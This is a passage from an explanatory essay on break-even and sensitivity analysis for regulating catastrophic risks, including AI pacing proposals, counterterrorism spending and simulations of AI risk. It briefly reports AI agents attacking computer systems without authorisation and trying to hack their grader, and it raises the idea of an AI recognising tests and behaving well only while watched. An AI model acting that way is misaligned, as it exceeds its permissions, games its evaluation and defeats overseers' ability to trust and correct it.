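A company could then challenge the rule in court. Judges normally ask whether an agency gave sensible reasons for its choices, and don't require it to have found the correct probability. That favours an agency that admits its estimate is a judgement and explains the reasoning behind it. Judges are sometimes stricter, as in the asbestos and shareholder rulings. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so an AI rule based on a vaguely worded statute might be struck down before the court examined the agency's figures.

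### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was his alarm at what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

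In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it in research on later ones. Anthropic said it would begin with 14 days. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

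The public case for waiting contains some parts of a cost-benefit analysis. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That estimate starts from a real incident that did little damage, so the larger figure comes from imagining the same behaviour in a stronger system. As for the benefit of waiting, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk", but an analyst would need to know by how much.

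Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Alexander's conversion between time and computing power, a six-week delay is equivalent to raising training costs by about 14% to 30%, though the loss would be much smaller if every competitor had to wait too.

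Within two days, Gould and Bostock (2026) published an outside estimate of the proposal's effect, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. If that is right, the 60-day wait would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The result depends on an uncertain forecast of how fast AI will improve itself, but the reason the delays are short is easy to follow and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

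Bostrom's argument implies that the same delay would also do harm. About 21 million people, or 0.26% of the world's population, would die during those 126 days, and some of them might have lived much longer if superintelligence had arrived earlier. For someone who accepts Bostrom's hopes and counts only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by roughly a quarter of a percentage point or more. Someone who doubts that AI will cure ageing soon could ignore nearly all of this harm.

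Other critics disagree with Amodei about how safety depends on time. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks it needs an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks 14 days amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. In Bostrom's terms, both critics expect the risk to fall slowly from a high level. Some of the longest recommended waits in his basic model occur in such cases, unless the risk falls so slowly that waiting achieves almost nothing.

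Earlier proposals in 2026 relied even more on work not yet done. In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that it largely failed to define the methods of measurement, the danger thresholds and the institutions that would assess companies. An agency can't estimate how many companies will fail a test, or what failing will cost them, until someone designs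 the test.

A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked companies to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify. It described coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter doesn't help readers who are unsure of this to estimate the benefits, and they are the ones who would have most use for an estimate.

### What people can now measure

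In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that forecasters had almost no relevant observations of AI getting out of control, but that has partly changed. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is one observation, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If companies had to report every such incident, as several of the proposals would require, analysts could estimate how often AI agents attack systems without permission and whether the rate was rising. They would also need to know how many agents were running, since ten incidents among a thousand agents is a far higher rate than ten among a billion.

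The speed of progress is harder for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research is inside the companies. That may change, since Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. Their job includes checking safety practices and reporting incidents, but they could also record how much AI speeds up the company's research.

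Analysts can also use tests that measure what AI systems can do. In the 2025 study of epidemics, experts linked a fivefold increase in the yearly risk to models' scores on such tests. The size of that increase is still the experts' opinion, because an attacker would need more than a model that can answer questions about viruses.

These measurements improve some inputs much more than others. Faster progress shortens the time available, but this barely changes some results. When Jones shortened the period before the danger from ten years to five, his recommended spending rose only from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP. Faster progress matters more to Gould and Bostock's result, which depends directly on how much a new model speeds up research.

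A count of incidents also doesn't show how a small incident would become a catastrophe. Nobody knows whether attacks by AI agents follow a regular pattern from small to large, as asteroid impacts do. A simple projection could be too high because companies change their safeguards after each incident, or too low because a more capable system may behave differently from the one that caused the incident.

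Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build it. If he is right, an analyst needs to estimate the risk with and without a rule, and include companies' voluntary precautions in the estimate without it. Anthropic already plans to wait 14 days, so a law requiring 60 days would add only 46 to its wait, but might add the full 60 for a competitor that has promised nothing.

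The effect of a rule is still the least measured input, but Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, and the wait could produce some evidence. Outside evaluators could record which serious faults they found during each wait, how long each took to find, and whether the company would have caught it anyway. If they were still finding serious faults on the thirteenth day, there would be a reason to wait longer. A 60-day rule would be harder to justify if they found nothing after the third day, unless their tests were too weak to detect serious faults.

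## How likely must a disaster be for a rule to be worth its cost?

An analyst who can't defend any particular value of *p* can instead work out how high it would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House manual for agencies, recommends it for rules with important benefits that nobody can quantify.

A rule breaks even when its expected benefit, *p* × *e* × *L*, equals its cost, *C*. Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives

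break-even *p* = *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

The laboratory rule costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion pandemic. It is worth its cost if, without it, the chance of laboratory accidents starting such a pandemic would be above 0.2% a year ($2 billion ÷ (10% × $10 trillion)), or once in 500 years. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 2% a year, or once in 50 years. If it removes 30%, the threshold falls to about 0.07%, or once in 1,500 years.

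People who disagree about *p* can now see whether their disagreement matters. Analysts who put it at 1% and 5% would both support the rule, so the minister doesn't need to find out which of them is right. The analysts who put it at 1% and 0.01% are on opposite sides of the threshold. One expects the rule to yield $10 billion a year and the other $100 million, so they would disagree only if its cost fell between those amounts. Both would support it at $50 million and reject it at $15 billion.

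Breaking a rule into parts can narrow the disagreement further. Suppose that inspections cost $400 million a year and remove 8% of the risk, while new ventilation costs $1.6 billion a year and removes another 2%. Inspections break even when *p* is 0.05%, and ventilation when it is 0.8%. If ministers judge the rule only as a whole, one who puts *p* at 0.1% would reject it and one who puts it at 0.505% would accept it. If they judge the parts separately, both should keep the inspections and drop the ventilation, which even at 0.505% costs about $600 million a year more than it is worth.

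### Counterterrorism spending

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have used break-even analysis to criticise American security spending since the attacks of September 2001. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they put the cost of domestic counterterrorism at about $100 billion a year. They valued each life saved at $14 million, twice the usual figure in homeland security studies, because people dread terrorism more than familiar dangers and because attacks have costly side effects. At that value, the spending breaks even if it prevents about 7,100 deaths a year. Another version of the calculation uses $72 billion of spending and $15 million a life, which lowers the break-even point to about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had killed 19 people in the United States since the 2001 attacks, fewer than two a year.

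For comparison, the Los Angeles police cost $1.3 billion a year and would break even by saving about 185 lives at $7 million each. The city has some 300 homicides a year and about as many road deaths. It is easy to believe that without any police there would be at least 185 more deaths a year. The police also catch burglars and direct traffic.

Mueller and Stewart's fuller analysis covers property damage as well as deaths, and considers only the increase in security spending since 2001, which had reached $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public remove half of the risk, and that the new spending removes a further 45 percentage points. That is generous, since it leaves only 5% of the original danger. They expressed the threshold as a number of attacks like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to go off. Their result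 implies a loss of about $100 million for each successful attack, so the break-even number is

$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year.

For the new spending to be worth its cost, terrorists would have to carry out more than four such attacks every day if there were no security, and the new spending would have to stop two of them.

The obvious objection is that attacks may be rare because security deters them. If so, a count of recent attacks is weak evidence of how many there would be without it. Mueller and Stewart call this objection a "very considerable stretch". They also quote the journalist James Fallows, who explains that the argument never ends because a politician who supports more security can cite the absence of attacks as proof that it works and any new attack as proof that the country needs more.

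Their own assumptions support a better answer than the one they give. If terrorists would carry out 1,667 attacks a year without security, and security prevents 95% of them, about 83 would still succeed every year, and nothing close to that happened. Even if one attack a year had succeeded, a 95% reduction would imply only 20 a year without security. A defender of the spending who believes that security reduces 1,667 attacks a year to one has to believe that it prevents 99.94% of them, including those that terrorists never attempt because they expect to fail.

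Mueller and Stewart's comparison of terrorism with other hazards is less convincing as an answer to the argument that security deters attacks. Terrorists killed about 1 in 4 million Americans a year between 1970 and 2012, including the victims of 2001. A review of 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing substances found that regulators never acted on a yearly risk of death below 1 in 700,000. But the terrorism figure reflects the risk with security in place, and the calculation requires the risk without it. The Department of Homeland Security did not have a good estimate of that risk either. According to Mueller and Stewart, a 2012 evaluation found that one of the department's risk models had thousands of inputs and assumed that no attack could be deterred.

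A second objection is to the use of Times Square as the unit. The spending breaks even if attacks would cost $167 billion a year without security, whether from 1,667 small attacks or a few enormous ones. If an attack like that of September 2001 costs $200 billion, the threshold is five such attacks every six years. That still seems far too many, since the country had suffered only one in its history. But if a nuclear bomb in a city would cost $5 trillion, the threshold is 3.3% a year, or one bomb every 30 years. The lack of any nuclear attack in the 13 years after 2001 is poor evidence against that figure, because at that rate the chance of 13 years without one would be about 64% even if no security measure had any effect.

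Mueller and Stewart reply that people who fear a nuclear attack should support international agreements to track nuclear material and sting operations against smugglers, because most security spending would do little to stop an atomic explosion. This is an argument about *e*, the share of the risk that the spending removes. If the $75 billion removes 1% of the nuclear risk instead of 45%, it breaks even on nuclear attacks alone only if more than one a year would otherwise occur. The reply is sound within its limits, but it shows that a large enough *L* can make almost any spending programme seem worthwhile until someone asks what the money would prevent.

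The average for all security spending also combines measures that differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and air marshals about $180 million. Someone who accepted both figures could support the doors and oppose the marshals without deciding how great the threat of terrorism is.

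### AI accidents and AI research

The policy research organisation RAND has published two studies that apply the same reasoning to AI. According to RAND's summary, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger ask in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025) what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They estimated possible losses by analogy with cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. Losses in the resulting scenarios range from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

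The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 shows how such an analogy might work. The security company sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines and other businesses. Jackson gives an estimated cost of about $13 billion worldwide, including more than $5 billion for American firms. AI did not cause the failure, but an AI agent with access to many companies' systems might cause similar damage.

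Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of AI accidents on that scale. It breaks even if there would otherwise be 0.38 accidents a year, or about two every five years. If the government counts only American losses, at $5 billion per accident, the threshold rises to one accident a year. Officials could find out within about a decade whether accidents were that common, but they could never check a threshold of one pandemic in 500 years that way.

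Jackson thinks frequent accidents of this kind are likely. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for operators to intervene. If Jackson is right, much of the case for AI safeguards could rest on losses far smaller than those of a catastrophe, and companies' incident reports would show whether those losses were large enough to justify the safeguards.

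He also points out that many precautions against AI would be useful anyway. Better defences against an AI-assisted epidemic, for instance, would also help against a natural one. An analyst should subtract these benefits from the cost before calculating the threshold. If the laboratory rule also prevented $1.5 billion a year of ordinary infections and lost working time, its net cost would be $500 million and it would break even at 0.05% instead of 0.2%.

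RAND's second study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), is about research rather than rules. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it is a break-even analysis of whether a major national investment could be justified under plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

Research differs from a rule because it may produce nothing, so the calculation needs another factor, *q*, for the chance of success:

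break-even *p* = *C* ÷ (*q* × *e* × *L*).

For example, suppose a government spends $10 billion on research with a one in four chance of finding a method that would remove a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion AI accident over the next decade. Leaving discounting aside, the research breaks even if the chance of the accident over that decade is 20%. If the research also has an expected gain of $6 billion because companies would make greater use of more reliable AI, the threshold falls to 8%. If that expected gain is $10 billion, the research pays for itself even if the accident could never happen. A sceptic about AI disasters could therefore support the spending, but the case would then rely on another speculative number, the expected gain from greater use of AI.

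All these calculations require an estimate of the loss. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government get estimates from insurers for the most severe AI risks, as it does for terrorism. Besides the radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the terrorism scenarios include a cyberattack that takes down several cloud-computing platforms and a shipping-container bomb that wrecks a port, according to AI Frontiers.

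The answers would be useful for break-even analysis because insurers could base them on their records of property, staff and business contracts. But insurers would count only what they would have to pay. If insurance covered a third of the damage, using their figure for *L* would make the threshold three times too high and count against a rule worth having.

### Which side of the threshold?

Critics of break-even analysis object that a threshold cannot be used to decide on a rule until someone judges whether the real probability is above or below it. A minister who learns that the laboratory rule breaks even at 0.2% must still judge whether *p* is higher, and a prior belief can determine that judgement as easily as it could have determined an estimate of *p*.

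The wording of the threshold can also influence the judgement. A supporter can say that the laboratory rule pays for itself if it prevents just one pandemic every 5,000 years, which makes it sound well worth its cost. An opponent can say that the rule is a waste unless careless laboratories would start a pandemic every 500 years, which makes its supporters sound alarmist. Both statements describe the same threshold, because the rule prevents one in ten of the pandemics that careless laboratories would start.

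The law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, defended the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argued that an agency often knows a lower or upper bound on a benefit even when it cannot produce a single estimate. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the rule passes, and if the upper bound is below it, the rule fails. An agency may also be able to compare the benefit with something whose value it already knows.

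The Justice Department's 2012 rule against sexual abuse in prisons shows how bounds can help. The department estimated that full compliance would cost about $470 million a year and that about 209,000 people suffered abuse in prisons and jails each year, but it could not predict how much abuse the rule would prevent. The rule would break even if it spared about 1,700 of those people, or 0.8%. Someone who thought the rule would prevent 5% of cases and someone who thought 20% could both accept it, while an opponent would have to argue that it would prevent almost none.

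Bounds are harder to find for a disaster that has never happened. If *T* years have passed without one, a statistician can usually rule out yearly probabilities above about 3 ÷ *T*, because any higher probability would have given less than a 5% chance of avoiding the disaster for that long. Forty years without a laboratory pandemic therefore put *p* below about 7%. That is enough to reject a rule with the same effect that costs $75 billion a year, but the bound is too loose to help judge one that costs $2 billion. It would take about 1,500 years without a pandemic to show that *p* is below 0.2%.

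A record with no disasters, however short, cannot provide a lower bound above zero on the probability of one. Supporters of a rule against an unprecedented disaster have to get that bound from evidence about how the disaster would happen. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by counting small impacts. For the laboratory rule, the analyst multiplied five estimates and got a range for *p* of 0.09% to 12%, which includes the threshold. Someone who doubted the estimates would not accept even 0.09% as a lower bound.

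Sunstein accepted that an agency without useful bounds may be able to say only what would have to be true for its rule to be justified. That is still more informative than claiming that unquantified benefits justify the cost. With the EPA's arsenic rule, for example, anyone could ask whether preventing the illnesses the agency had left out was worth the missing $30 million a year, which is a much easier question than what all the rule's benefits were worth.

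Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that agencies should go further and put numbers on uncertain benefits, even if the first estimates are rough guesses. An agency that issues a rule has already decided, in effect, that the benefits are above the threshold. If it publishes its estimate, outsiders can criticize it and later analysts can improve it, as happened with the value of a statistical life.

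Daniel Farber, another law professor, was more doubtful about the method than Sunstein and saw a more limited role for it. He replied to Sunstein in *Breaking Bad?: The Uneasy Case for Regulatory Breakeven Analysis* (2014). In earlier work, he had recommended that agencies facing deep uncertainty use decision rules designed for cases where they cannot assign probabilities.

Masur and Posner's argument is strongest for benefits that analysts will estimate repeatedly. If nobody can collect evidence about *p*, a published guess of 0.5% will not improve, and other agencies may copy it as though it were a finding. Publishing the threshold first reduces that danger, because readers can see how much the case for the rule depends on the guess. An official can then add a best estimate and the reasons for it.

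A threshold can also show that an official's beliefs change to suit the decision. Suppose a ministry adopts the laboratory rule, which breaks even at 0.2%. A month later it rejects filters for the air leaving the same laboratories, although the filters would reduce the same risk and break even at 0.05%. If it considered only expected costs and benefits, the ministry believed that *p* was above 0.2% when it adopted the rule and below 0.05% when it rejected the filters. Those beliefs cannot both be right, whatever the true value of *p*. The ministry might have had another reason, such as a shortage of money that year, but it would have to give one.

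### Moving the dispute to another number

Break-even analysis solves for one unknown, so the threshold is only as reliable as the other inputs. Two officials who disagree about *e* will calculate different thresholds and may argue about those instead of about *p*. If both *p* and *e* are in doubt, the calculation can show only that *p* × *e* must exceed 0.02%, and the analyst has to vary them together.

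An analyst can instead solve for whichever input the parties find hardest to estimate:

break-even *e* = *C* ÷ (*p* × *L*).

The results of Jones's model of spending on AI safety depended partly on the probability of disaster, and so does the case for requiring AI companies to test their systems. Suppose that five companies each spend $500 million a year on testing, or 1% of the cost of a $50 billion training run, for a total of $2.5 billion a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert forecast of the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is fast. These forecasts come to about 0.03% and 0.14% a year.

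If a tenth of Americans died, the loss at $14.2 million per death would be about $480 trillion, roughly 16 times the country's yearly output. The $14.2 million comes from much smaller risks, so a cautious analyst might count only a tenth of the total, $48 trillion. To break even, testing would then have to remove about 19% of the risk if progress is slow and about 4% if it is fast. Counting the full $480 trillion would make both percentages a tenth as large.

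An expert who expects fast progress and thinks testing removes a fifth of the risk can support the rule without knowing *p* exactly. Another expert who accepts the same *p* might oppose it because they think a dangerous system would recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. They would disagree about whether testing works, and a more accurate forecast of catastrophe would not settle that. They could learn more by hiding known faults in AI systems and counting how many the testers found, although a high score would not prove that testers could catch a fault nobody had thought to plant.

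## What can sensitivity analysis show, and what can it hide?

An analyst who solves for one threshold has to hold every other input fixed. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the inputs to see which ones change the answer. The most common method of sensitivity analysis is the most likely to mislead.

### One input at a time

Most analysts vary one input at a time and hold the others fixed. Suppose *p* (1%), *e* (10%) and *L* ($10 trillion) in the laboratory example could each be too high or too low by a factor of three.

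| Inputs cut to a third | Net benefit a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $8 billion |
| *p* only | $1.3 billion |
| *e* only | $1.3 billion |
| *L* only | $1.3 billion |
| Any two | −$0.9 billion |
| All three | −$1.6 billion |

An analyst who changes one input at a time fills in only the first four rows and reports that the rule passes every time, even though any two of these errors together would make it fail. This method also hides how large the benefits could be. Tripling *p* or *e* alone adds $20 billion, but tripling both adds $80 billion.

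Statisticians say that two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. This happens whenever a calculation multiplies uncertain inputs. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that even multiplying price by quantity creates an interaction. If a calculation only adds its inputs, such as the costs of equipment, training and inspections, changing them one at a time fully shows how they affect the total.

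Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the combinations of three inputs as points in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. Every point the analyst reaches lies within the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs, that ball fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs, the cube has ten dimensions and the ball fills only 0.25% of it.

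Analysts have understandable reasons for varying one input at a time. If the result changes, they know which input caused it. They often trust their central estimates and don't want to stray far from them, and a model is more likely to crash when several inputs are extreme.

### Changing everything at once

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure of each of the three ranges above, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The rule then produces a gain in about 92% of the draws, and the middle 90% of the results run from a loss of $0.5 billion a year to a gain of $65 billion. Changing one input at a time would have missed the one in twelve chance of a loss.

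The draws have to reflect any correlations between the inputs. Drawing people's heights and weights separately, for example, can produce a six-foot adult who weighs 100 pounds (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021, *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a white paper for the US health department). In the laboratory example, carelessness might raise *p* and also raise *e*, because inspectors would find more to fix. Drawing the two separately would then understate the spread of the results.

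A simulation alone doesn't show which inputs cause the spread in its results, but analysts can find out by calculating Sobol indices. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance (the average squared distance of the results from their mean) that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. In the laboratory simulation, this index is 20% for each of *p*, *e* and *L*. The other 40% of the variance comes from interactions between inputs, which analysts can't detect by changing one input at a time. An input's total index also includes the interactions it takes part in, and is 49% for each of the three.

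But an input can account for much of the variance without mattering to the decision. Very large gains produce most of the variance in this simulation, and a minister would adopt the rule whether the gain was $50 billion or $100 billion a year.

### What it would be worth to know *p*

Value of information measures an input's importance by its effect on the decision. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 70% chance that *p* is 0.01%, in which case the rule loses $1.9 billion a year, and a 30% chance that it is 1%, in which case the rule gains $8 billion. Then

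adopting the rule now = 0.3 × $8 billion − 0.7 × $1.9 billion = $1.07 billion a year

learning *p* first = 0.3 × $8 billion + 0.7 × $0 = $2.4 billion a year.

If the minister learns that *p* is 0.01%, the rule is dropped and nothing is lost. Knowing *p* is therefore worth up to $1.33 billion a year. This figure depends on the minister's prior beliefs as much as the estimate of net benefit does:

| Confidence that *p* is 1% | Best decision without an inquiry | Value of knowing *p*, a year |
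| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Reject | $400 million |
| 10% | Reject | $800 million |
| 30% | Adopt | $1.33 billion |
| 90% | Adopt | $190 million |
| 100% | Adopt | Nothing |

The sceptic who gives the higher figure a 10% chance of being right and the supporter who gives it 90% disagree about the rule, but both should want an inquiry that would settle the question for less than $190 million a year. Such an inquiry would be worth nothing only to someone already certain which figure is right.

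Few inquiries settle a question like this, so the value of one depends on how accurate it is. For the minister who is 30% sure, an inquiry that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $580 million a year. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the minister would still adopt the rule after an unfavourable report. Forty more years without a laboratory pandemic would not change the decision either. The minister's confidence would fall from 30% to 22%, and the rule is worth adopting at anything above 19%.

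Baxter and colleagues write that an agency may have good reason to delay a rule while it learns more, but should count the harm that continues in the meantime. If the minister waits a year for a conclusive inquiry, the expected loss is $1.07 billion in that year and the expected gain is $1.33 billion in every later year. The minister could avoid the loss by adopting the rule at once and repealing it if *p* turned out to be low, but laboratories could not recover what they had already spent on ventilation.

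The same arithmetic can show that a large uncertainty doesn't matter to the decision. Suppose the pandemic is equally likely to cost $7 trillion or $13 trillion. The minister's expected gain from the rule is $0.15 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second. The minister adopts the rule in both cases, so learning only the cost of the pandemic is worth nothing.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compare three protection systems costing €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The more expensive systems are stronger, and the middle one has the lowest expected total of cost and damage. The damage from a failure is very uncertain, but learning its size would be worth only about €2,000 because it would hardly ever change the choice. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would be worth the most, €459,000,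 because the buyer could save €2 million if that system turned out to be strong enough. An analyst who varied only the inputs that affect the recommended system would never examine the cheapest system's strength.

Straub and colleagues show that Sobol indices agree with the value of information when the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. This kind of loss reasonably describes some design problems, such as how much capacity to build, but not a yes-or-no decision about a rule.

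### Simulating an AI catastrophe

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates used simulation to argue that AI is less dangerous than most people worried about it believe. The essay estimates the chance that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity if someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that put the risk at 15%.

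In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided such a catastrophe into steps, all of which must happen for it to occur. Bates adapted them into six questions and asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones had occurred. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. But the respondents disagreed widely about some steps, so Bates ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he drew one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six. His headline figure from these simulations was 1.6%.

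Bates correctly explains that so many of the simulated risks were low because high and low answers don't cancel out when people multiply probabilities. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and a last step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more.

The simulations do not justify the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean. Bates converted the 5,000 results into odds, approximated the 5,000th root of their product and converted the result back to a probability. Critics pointed out that the ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%. A minister calculating expected losses needs the ordinary average. Similarly, someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should use 0.505%. The 5% of simulations with the highest risk contribute about 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average alone, so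 anyone who accepts those simulations as a fair picture of the possibilities must put the overall risk above 1.6%.

Bates replied that there are good arguments for using the geometric mean to combine different people's forecasts, and that he cared more about the spread of the results than any average. But each simulated forecast combined answers from up to six people, and perhaps none of them would have accepted the product of those answers. The ordinary average of the simulated forecasts didn't require a simulation, because with independent draws it approaches the product of the ordinary averages for the six questions, 9.74%. The first figure, 18.7%, was higher because Bates had used geometric means of the odds within each question before multiplying. The same survey therefore gives about 19%, 10% or 2%, depending on how and when the analyst takes averages.

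The model's six-step structure was another assumption. All six steps must happen for a catastrophe to occur, so someone who has no idea about any of them and answers 50% each time gets a 1.6% risk. If any one of six such events were enough to cause a catastrophe, the same answers would imply 98.4%. Hardly anyone thinks AI risk works like that, but several critics thought there was more than one route to disaster, and a model with more routes would give a higher total. Bates agreed that the structure needed a separate study.

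He also warned that his method fails when answers are correlated. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, picking answers at random separates answers that tend to occur together and lowers the ordinary average.

Bates tested the sensitivity of his results by repeating the exercise with only the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, with figures based on those of Carlsmith and his reviewers, and with six steps merged into four. Low risks remained common each time. But in every version he multiplied the steps and drew the answers independently, so the checks could not show how much those choices mattered. When a reader later asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, Bates removed the lowest tenth, and the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

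### What the analyst leaves fixed

An analyst can make any input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range. Suppose the laboratory analyst allows *p* to be wrong by a factor of only 1.2 and leaves the ranges for *e* and *L* unchanged. The first-order index for *p* falls from 20% to less than 1%. A reader might conclude that the probability of a pandemic hardly matters, when the index is low only because the analyst assumed little uncertainty about that probability.

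Saltelli and colleagues say modellers are tempted to adjust input ranges until the answer looks firm, because the people who commission a cost-benefit analysis may not want to hear that the result could be either a large loss or a large gain. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, warn that people may also exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment.

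Testing a wide range of values can't reveal an effect that the formula leaves out. If the laboratory rule also prevents valuable discoveries, that loss won't appear in the result, whatever values *p*, *e* and *L* take. The analysis may also be wrong about the direction of the rule's effect. If strict rules push dangerous experiments into less careful countries, the rule could increase the risk, which would make *e* negative. The analyst's range of 3% to 30% for *e* excludes that possibility.

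In *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing to deal with such problems. The auditor examines the choices behind a model as well as its inputs. Lo Piano and colleagues set out a seven-point checklist for this. The auditor asks whether the mathematics is more elaborate than the evidence supports, what the modellers have assumed without saying so, and whether they have hidden or inflated the uncertainty. The auditor also checks whether the modellers tested their most influential assumptions before critics did, whether outsiders can inspect the model, and whether it answers the right question, including for the people who stand to lose. The seventh point is a thorough sensitivity analysis.

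One of their examples is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Its organisers publish a margin of error for each country's score, but that margin leaves out the effect of excluding pupils with special educational needs or recent immigrants. In some countries and years, these exclusions removed more than 5% of the pupils who should have taken part, exceeding the organisers' own limit. A country's place in the rankings could therefore be much less certain than its published margin suggests.

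Auditors have prior beliefs too, and a determined opponent of a model can always find one more untested assumption. Lo Piano and colleagues say that their checklist can help people take a model apart as well as build one. A fair reply to a critic is to ask how large an omission would have to be to change the decision. If the critic says that the laboratory analyst left out lost discoveries, those discoveries would have to be worth at least $8 billion a year to change it.

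### What analysts do in practice

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 across 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42% changed one input at a time. That method is adequate for linear models, but only 7% of the models were clearly linear, and the reviewers couldn't tell for another 32%. In economics and finance, eight papers changed one input at a time and five varied the inputs together. The reviewers chose highly cited work because they expected it to be better than average, so ordinary practice may be worse.

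The word "false" in their title is too strong, since an analyst can reach the right conclusion by a poor method. Some of the reviewers also helped develop the methods they recommend, but that doesn't weaken their argument about the cube, which is plain geometry.

Kozlova and Yeomans examined 131 papers on real options, meaning the value of being free to delay or change an investment. All of them mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. Two thirds tested between two and five inputs, and two thirds changed one input at a time. Only four papers varied all the inputs together and measured the importance of each. Economists who study real options specialise in decisions under uncertainty, so a lack of mathematical training is unlikely to explain the limited testing.

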